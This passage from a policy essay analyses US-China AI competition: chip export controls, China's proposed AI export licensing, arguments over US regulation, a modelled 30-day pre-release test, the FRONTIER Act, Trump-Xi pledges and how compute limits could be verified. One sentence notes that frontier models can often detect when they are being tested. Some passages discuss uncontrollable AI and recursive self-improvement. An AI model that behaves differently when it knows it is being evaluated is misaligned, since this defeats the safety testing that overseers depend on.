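Even without export controls, money would have limited how much compute Chinese companies could buy. According to Rhodium Group's figures, they are investing about a sixth as much in AI infrastructure in 2026 as companies are investing in American data centres. If they could buy the same equipment at the same prices, they would get about a sixth as much compute, little more than the one-seventh that China has received since 2022. By the lag formula, that increase would shorten their lag by less than a month at g = 24. This comparison understates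 the effect of the controls, though, because Chinese companies would probably invest more if they could buy better chips.

Supporters and opponents of export controls both cite China's efforts to make its own chips. Huawei's rising AI chip revenue suggests that restrictions have helped it find customers, but its output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, largely because of restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory. Chip bans have probably made China more determined to make its own, while the equipment controls have slowed its progress. China's refusal to let in most of Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that it would want its own industry whatever the US allowed.

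#### What they cost companies outside China

American chip companies have lost sales but are still growing fast. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China was about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter. Total revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier.

The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because Nvidia has a backlog of orders for its newest chips. Both could be right if Jefferies is counting lost sales to data centres that serve Chinese companies and Kress is counting the customers who would replace them.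 The cost would be easier to see if demand elsewhere fell and Nvidia had chips left over.

Makers of chipmaking equipment are more exposed. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue in 2026 to come from China. The final version of the Match Act is slightly less strict on such companies than earlier drafts. It would let them service restricted machines already in China if they had American permission, whereas a previous version would have banned this entirely. The Dutch and Japanese companies would still bear much of the cost of a policy that the American government chose.

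### China's proposal to control its own AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The United States has more to withhold in chips than in other areas. China has fewer good chips but publishes many of the world's most widely used open models, and its proposed controls concentrate on models, agents and the methods behind them.

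According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban outright the export of AI that is very good at attacking computer systems, models trained on the most sensitive class of Chinese data, and advanced agents for military or core government work. Exporters of frontier models would need a licence. A model would count as frontier if, for example, it had at least 2 trillion parameters, used at least 10^26 operations in training or appeared in the top ten of a major ranking. Kimi K3 would meet the size threshold, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

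These rules have broad exceptions, so they may threaten China's open-weight strategy less than they seem to. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and that new open-source exports would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

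China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Those aims explain the ban on powerful hacking tools better than they explain the limits on chip design and large computing clusters, which are mainly of economic value. The Indian Express opinion article *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that Beijing is changing little today but giving itself the power to slow or stop exports later. Beijing cannot recall weights that companies have already published, but the power to refuse a licence for the next model gives it some influence over foreigners who expect to use that model.

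Part of the plan is already in force. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance. It adds that the requirement also covers deals that would put Chinese technology under foreign control. The requirement may discourage start-ups from following Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it.

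Beijing faces much the same choice as Washington. Unrestricted exports of models win users abroad, while restrictions keep valuable technology from rivals and give the government more power over those who depend on it. The two countries have recently moved in opposite directions on model weights. In November BIS formally abolished a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced American models, a month after China proposed controlling the weights of its own.

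## Which definitions of winning favour regulation or agreements between rivals?

People who see AI as a race tend to distrust regulation because it restricts their own country's developers, whereas export controls slow a rival. David Sacks, who had given up his title as Trump's AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, made their case the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes him complaining about bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. He wanted companies to innovate without asking permission, as they had on the early internet, while the government dealt with risks "in a targeted way."

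Sacks was probably thinking of Anthropic. Five weeks earlier, the company had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a developer's worldwide revenue.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, rests on the same idea that American companies cannot win under burdensome rules. Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against freezing state AI laws for ten years.

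The White House has opposed fairly light rules too. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, but not to get approval before releasing a model. In February 2026 the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it failed in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Yet in June Trump issued an order asking developers to give the government early access to their models.

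The argument that regulation loses the race assumes that rules delay developers substantially, that the lead is small enough for the delay to matter, and that rivals don't face similar rules. Kimi K3 is evidence only that the lead is small. Federal agencies had no power to approve models when it came out, so its release can't show that such a power slows American developers. In September, Trump himself estimated the lead at a year or more, which suggests that a short delay would not erase it.

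### Is China free of such rules?

China has required approval for public chatbots since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. In practice, this rule covers every major chatbot. Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated content.

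These rules are mainly about political control. They forbid content that threatens state power or contradicts socialist values, and they exempt research, internal use and services offered only abroad. A developer could probably train a model with dangerous hacking skills and publish its weights without breaking the rules. The export controls China proposed in October 2026 would go further by requiring licences for frontier models, though with easier procedures for open-weight releases.

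So Chinese companies need government approval before launch, but the approval process mostly doesn't test for catastrophic risks. They have stayed within months of the American frontier under this requirement. That makes it hard to believe that requiring approval before launch is always ruinous, though nobody knows how much faster they would have progressed without it.

### What would a 30-day test cost?

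Suppose the American lead is between four and seven months, and a law requires every American developer to wait 30 days for an outside test before releasing a frontier model. For a single release, the lead would shrink to between three and six months.

The effect on later releases depends on whether the developer's researchers can work on the next model during the test. If they can, every release comes out 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow. If they have to stop, each test adds another month of delay. A developer that needs three months of work for each model would then release one every four months instead of every three, and its lead would shrink by a month with each release.

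| How the test works | Starting lead of 4 months | Starting lead of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the next model continues | Stays at 3 months | Stays at 6 months |
| Work stops, and each model takes 6 months | Gone after 28 months | Gone after 49 months |
| Work stops, and each model takes 3 months | Gone after 16 months | Gone after 28 months |

A test before release does not have to interrupt other work, so the first row is the realistic one for most proposals. Even that row may overstate how much a test would reduce the American lead. American companies often keep finished models for weeks or months already, and a test could take place in that time. Chinese developers also learn from American models once they are public, so a later release delays them too.

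The calculation depends on the agency meeting the 30-day limit. If an agency had too few testers and took 120 days, a four-month lead would disappear with the first release. Sacks's warning about bureaucracy is most persuasive here, and is a reason to write a deadline into the law and pay for enough staff. The June 2026 draft of a bipartisan AI bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing body, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

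### "Mutually Assured Deregulation" and its opponents

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks trading safety for speed is a mistake. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a month of extra speed always does more for national security than the safety a country gives up to get it. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but argues that deregulation would make sense only if a lead lasted, rules slowed developers down and going faster made the country safer. He rejects all three claims.

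On the first, he points out that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. Those figures come from Arena's ratings, where percentages mean very little. Measured in months, the American lead shows no sign of disappearing. Chinese developers soon match each American model, but by then American developers have released a newer one. An opponent of regulation can fairly argue that a short lead is still worth having if a country can keep renewing it.

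Abiri also argues that good rules often help industry. He says they reduce uncertainty about who is liable when something goes wrong, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. But a car maker can adapt to a new standard over several years, whereas an AI developer might lose its place in a few months. These findings are therefore better evidence that regulation need not ruin an industry than that it wouldn't set a developer back in a close race.

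His third argument is about security over three periods. He expects weak rules to help hackers and propagandists in the near term. He thinks AI could later guide small groups through making biological weapons, and that competition could eventually push developers into building AGI that nobody can control.

Axios notes that American regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese laboratory releases. If a Chinese model could help make a weapon, blocking an American one would achieve much less. Some safeguards work whichever model someone uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for.

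Industry's main complaint is cost. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade group CCIA, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. State legislatures passed 131 AI laws in 2025. The estimate is an argument against having many different state laws, and has little to do with whether a few developers should test their strongest models.

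People who expect an intelligence explosion have a more serious objection. If progress is about to become ten times faster, a lead of a few months could grow into one of several years, and Abiri could not dismiss it as temporary. He would have to reply that nobody would control what the winner built. The dispute therefore depends on how hard alignment is and whether a test would reveal that it had failed.

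### The FRONTIER Act

Congress's main attempt at a compromise is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's duties from the sponsors' summary, and a waiting period before release is not among them.

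The government would license competing organisations to do the audits and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. This lets testing methods improve without a new law each time. But if developers choose their own auditors, strict auditors might lose business to lenient ones. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

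The threshold may become less effective over time. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, a developer could in a year match the capability of today's 10^26-operation model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

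As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding their own duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would replace the frontier safety laws that California, New York and Illinois already have, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The June draft limited its ban on state rules to three years unless Congress renewed it. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

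Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Her version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go on without him. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but by 1 December Trahan had published only an outline of the new version. Pending bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats will fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

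### Who should want mandatory testing?

Testing has a mixed effect on market share. A developer that releases a model a month late loses some sales to rivals, but it can keep selling the old one. Banks, hospitals and foreign governments may be more willing to buy from a company that has passed an independent audit, especially if its Chinese competitors have not. Developers could pay for audits without a law, but a law adds the threat that a careless auditor will lose its licence, which should make a passed audit more believable. The June draft also treated standards as part of the contest for markets. It would have had American agencies promote American-developed standards abroad with like-minded governments, expressly excluding China.

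If winning means adoption, a month's delay to a new model hardly matters, because businesses take years to reorganise their work. Rules on how companies use AI matter far more. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, points to online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it. Conflicting requirements like these are hardest on small companies. The FRONTIER Act would put its lightest duties on companies that only use other developers' tools, so someone who wants American businesses to adopt AI faster has little reason to oppose it. They might support it because it would replace several state laws with one, though Trahan's rewrite would lose part of that advantage.

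A 30-day test before release is short compared with the 18 months that security approval for new military software can take. But Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, so the test would lengthen the time from completion to use from 30 days to 60. The armed forces could avoid this delay by trying out the model while the testers had it. Testing can also help the armed forces by stopping a developer from publishing a tool that an enemy could use, particularly an open-weight one, which nobody can withdraw after release.

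People who believe that superintelligence decides everything have the best reason to fear delay, but a test before release might cause almost none. A laboratory that is automating its own research uses its best model internally long before customers see it, and could go through an intelligence explosion without releasing anything. A release test would therefore do little to make such a race safer. Audits of recursive self-improvement, as in Trahan's outline, would cover the dangerous stage, but they could also set the leader back more. If an audit held up the leader for one month just before its progress became ten times faster, its lead would peak at 60 months of progress at the old pace instead of 70.

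Anyone who counts only controllable AI as a win should usually accept that trade-off. A law would also solve a problem that export controls cannot, because it would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once, so none of them could gain by skipping the test. The benefit depends on tests that find real dangers, but frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. It also depends on someone having the power to stop a model that fails. Anthropic's proposal includes that power for releases, while Fathom's complaint suggests that the FRONTIER Act would reserve it for emergencies.

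### What Trump and Xi agreed, and what they refused

American law can't slow a Chinese laboratory, so people worried about developers in both countries look to agreements. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. CBS News reports that the two governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

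Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He said this had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

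The pledge to keep humans in control of military AI has little substance. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in none of the written statements from the meeting. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi only as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

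Much depends on how "involved" and "major" are defined. With Maven's help, American forces struck roughly one target in Iran every three minutes. An officer who approves targets at that rate is involved in each decision but may have no time to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. He says China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents.

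Trump has refused anything that would slow AI development. On 13 September he rejected calls from the heads of leading AI companies for a slowdown, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Yeni Safak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*). Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). A week after the summit, he again dismissed calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

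China did not ask for a slowdown either. Its foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune story, reports that in China the proposals looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead. That suspicion is reasonable, because if both countries stopped for a year, China would still be about seven months behind.

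### Where both countries can gain

Defining winning as market share leaves the least room for agreement, because one country can gain share only if the other loses it. The two governments could still agree on common technical standards that made the whole market larger, but they would keep competing over how to divide it.

Defining winning as adoption leaves the most room for regulation or agreements between rivals. A Chinese hospital that uses AI well takes nothing from an American one, and both would benefit from sharing what they learn about errors. In Washington, Xi described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers (Financial Express' *US-China talks*). That description fits a contest over adoption quite well, but it also suits China's interests, because China is behind in models and would like the United States to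 stop withholding chips.

Armed forces compete for relative power, so neither side will readily give up a weapon that works. But both would lose from a war that began with a software fault, which is why rivals could agree on an incident channel and a pledge about human decisions. Bessent exaggerated when he said the pledge had nothing to do with competition. If software decides faster than people, keeping the pledge slows each side down and puts it at a disadvantage if the other side breaks it.

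If the first superintelligence brings permanent dominance, the leader has little reason to stop, and the follower has little reason to accept a freeze that leaves it behind. A deal becomes attractive only when both sides doubt that they would win, or doubt that the winner could control what it had built. The second doubt is the basis of the fifth definition, under which an uncontrollable system is a defeat for everyone. Even then, each side benefits from holding back only if its rival is likely enough to do the same, and a promise alone may not convince it that the rival will.

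### What would inspectors have to check?

An incident channel needs hardly any verification, because if one side hides an accident, the other is little worse off than it would have been without the channel.

The military pledge is much harder to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the requirement in minutes. The two countries could practise using the crisis line and exchange written rules on which decisions people must make. Those steps would show how each side understood the pledge, but not whether either would keep it in a war.

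A limit on training would give inspectors something physical to count. Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 chip does about 3 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, so a 90-day training run of that size needs about 43,000 of them. At the world average of 0.7 kilowatts each, they would use 30 megawatts. Inspectors could find a site that large through satellite images and electricity records. They would still have to find out what its chips were doing, because a data centre serving customers can look much the same from outside as one training a model.

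Better methods would make the job harder every year. If efficiency rises sixfold annually, this is what a developer would need to match the same model:

| Years after the agreement | H100s for 90 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43,000 | 30 megawatts |
| 1 | 7,200 | 5 megawatts |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.8 megawatts |

The limit would therefore have to fall each year to hold capability steady, and after two years a cluster large enough to be banned could fit in an ordinary building.

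Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Very few companies can make advanced processors and memory, so counting new chips as they leave the factory is feasible. Existing chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. The difference between those figures is enough chips for about 30 such training runs at once. The Chip Security Act's location checks would help with American chips sold from now on, but not with Huawei's chips or those already in China.

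Inspectors would need access to a cluster's records to see what it is running, and neither country wants to show a rival its methods. A jointly built device could report only how much computing a job used, but both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it. Checking released models is easier, since each country can test the other's public models without permission, as CAISI and the UK's AISI did with Kimi K3. An agreement to test models before release could start with such tests. It would miss any model a laboratory kept for itself, and nobody can prove that a laboratory has deleted a model, since even Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive at one byte per parameter.

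How often inspectors must visit depends on how fast a country that cheats could make progress. If two countries had stopped AI research and one secretly resumed at its old pace, inspections every three months would limit its gain to three months of progress. If AI had made its research ten times faster, it could gain the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the old pace between visits. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce if the countries reached it before they automated AI research, but their leaders have less reason at that stage to think they need one.
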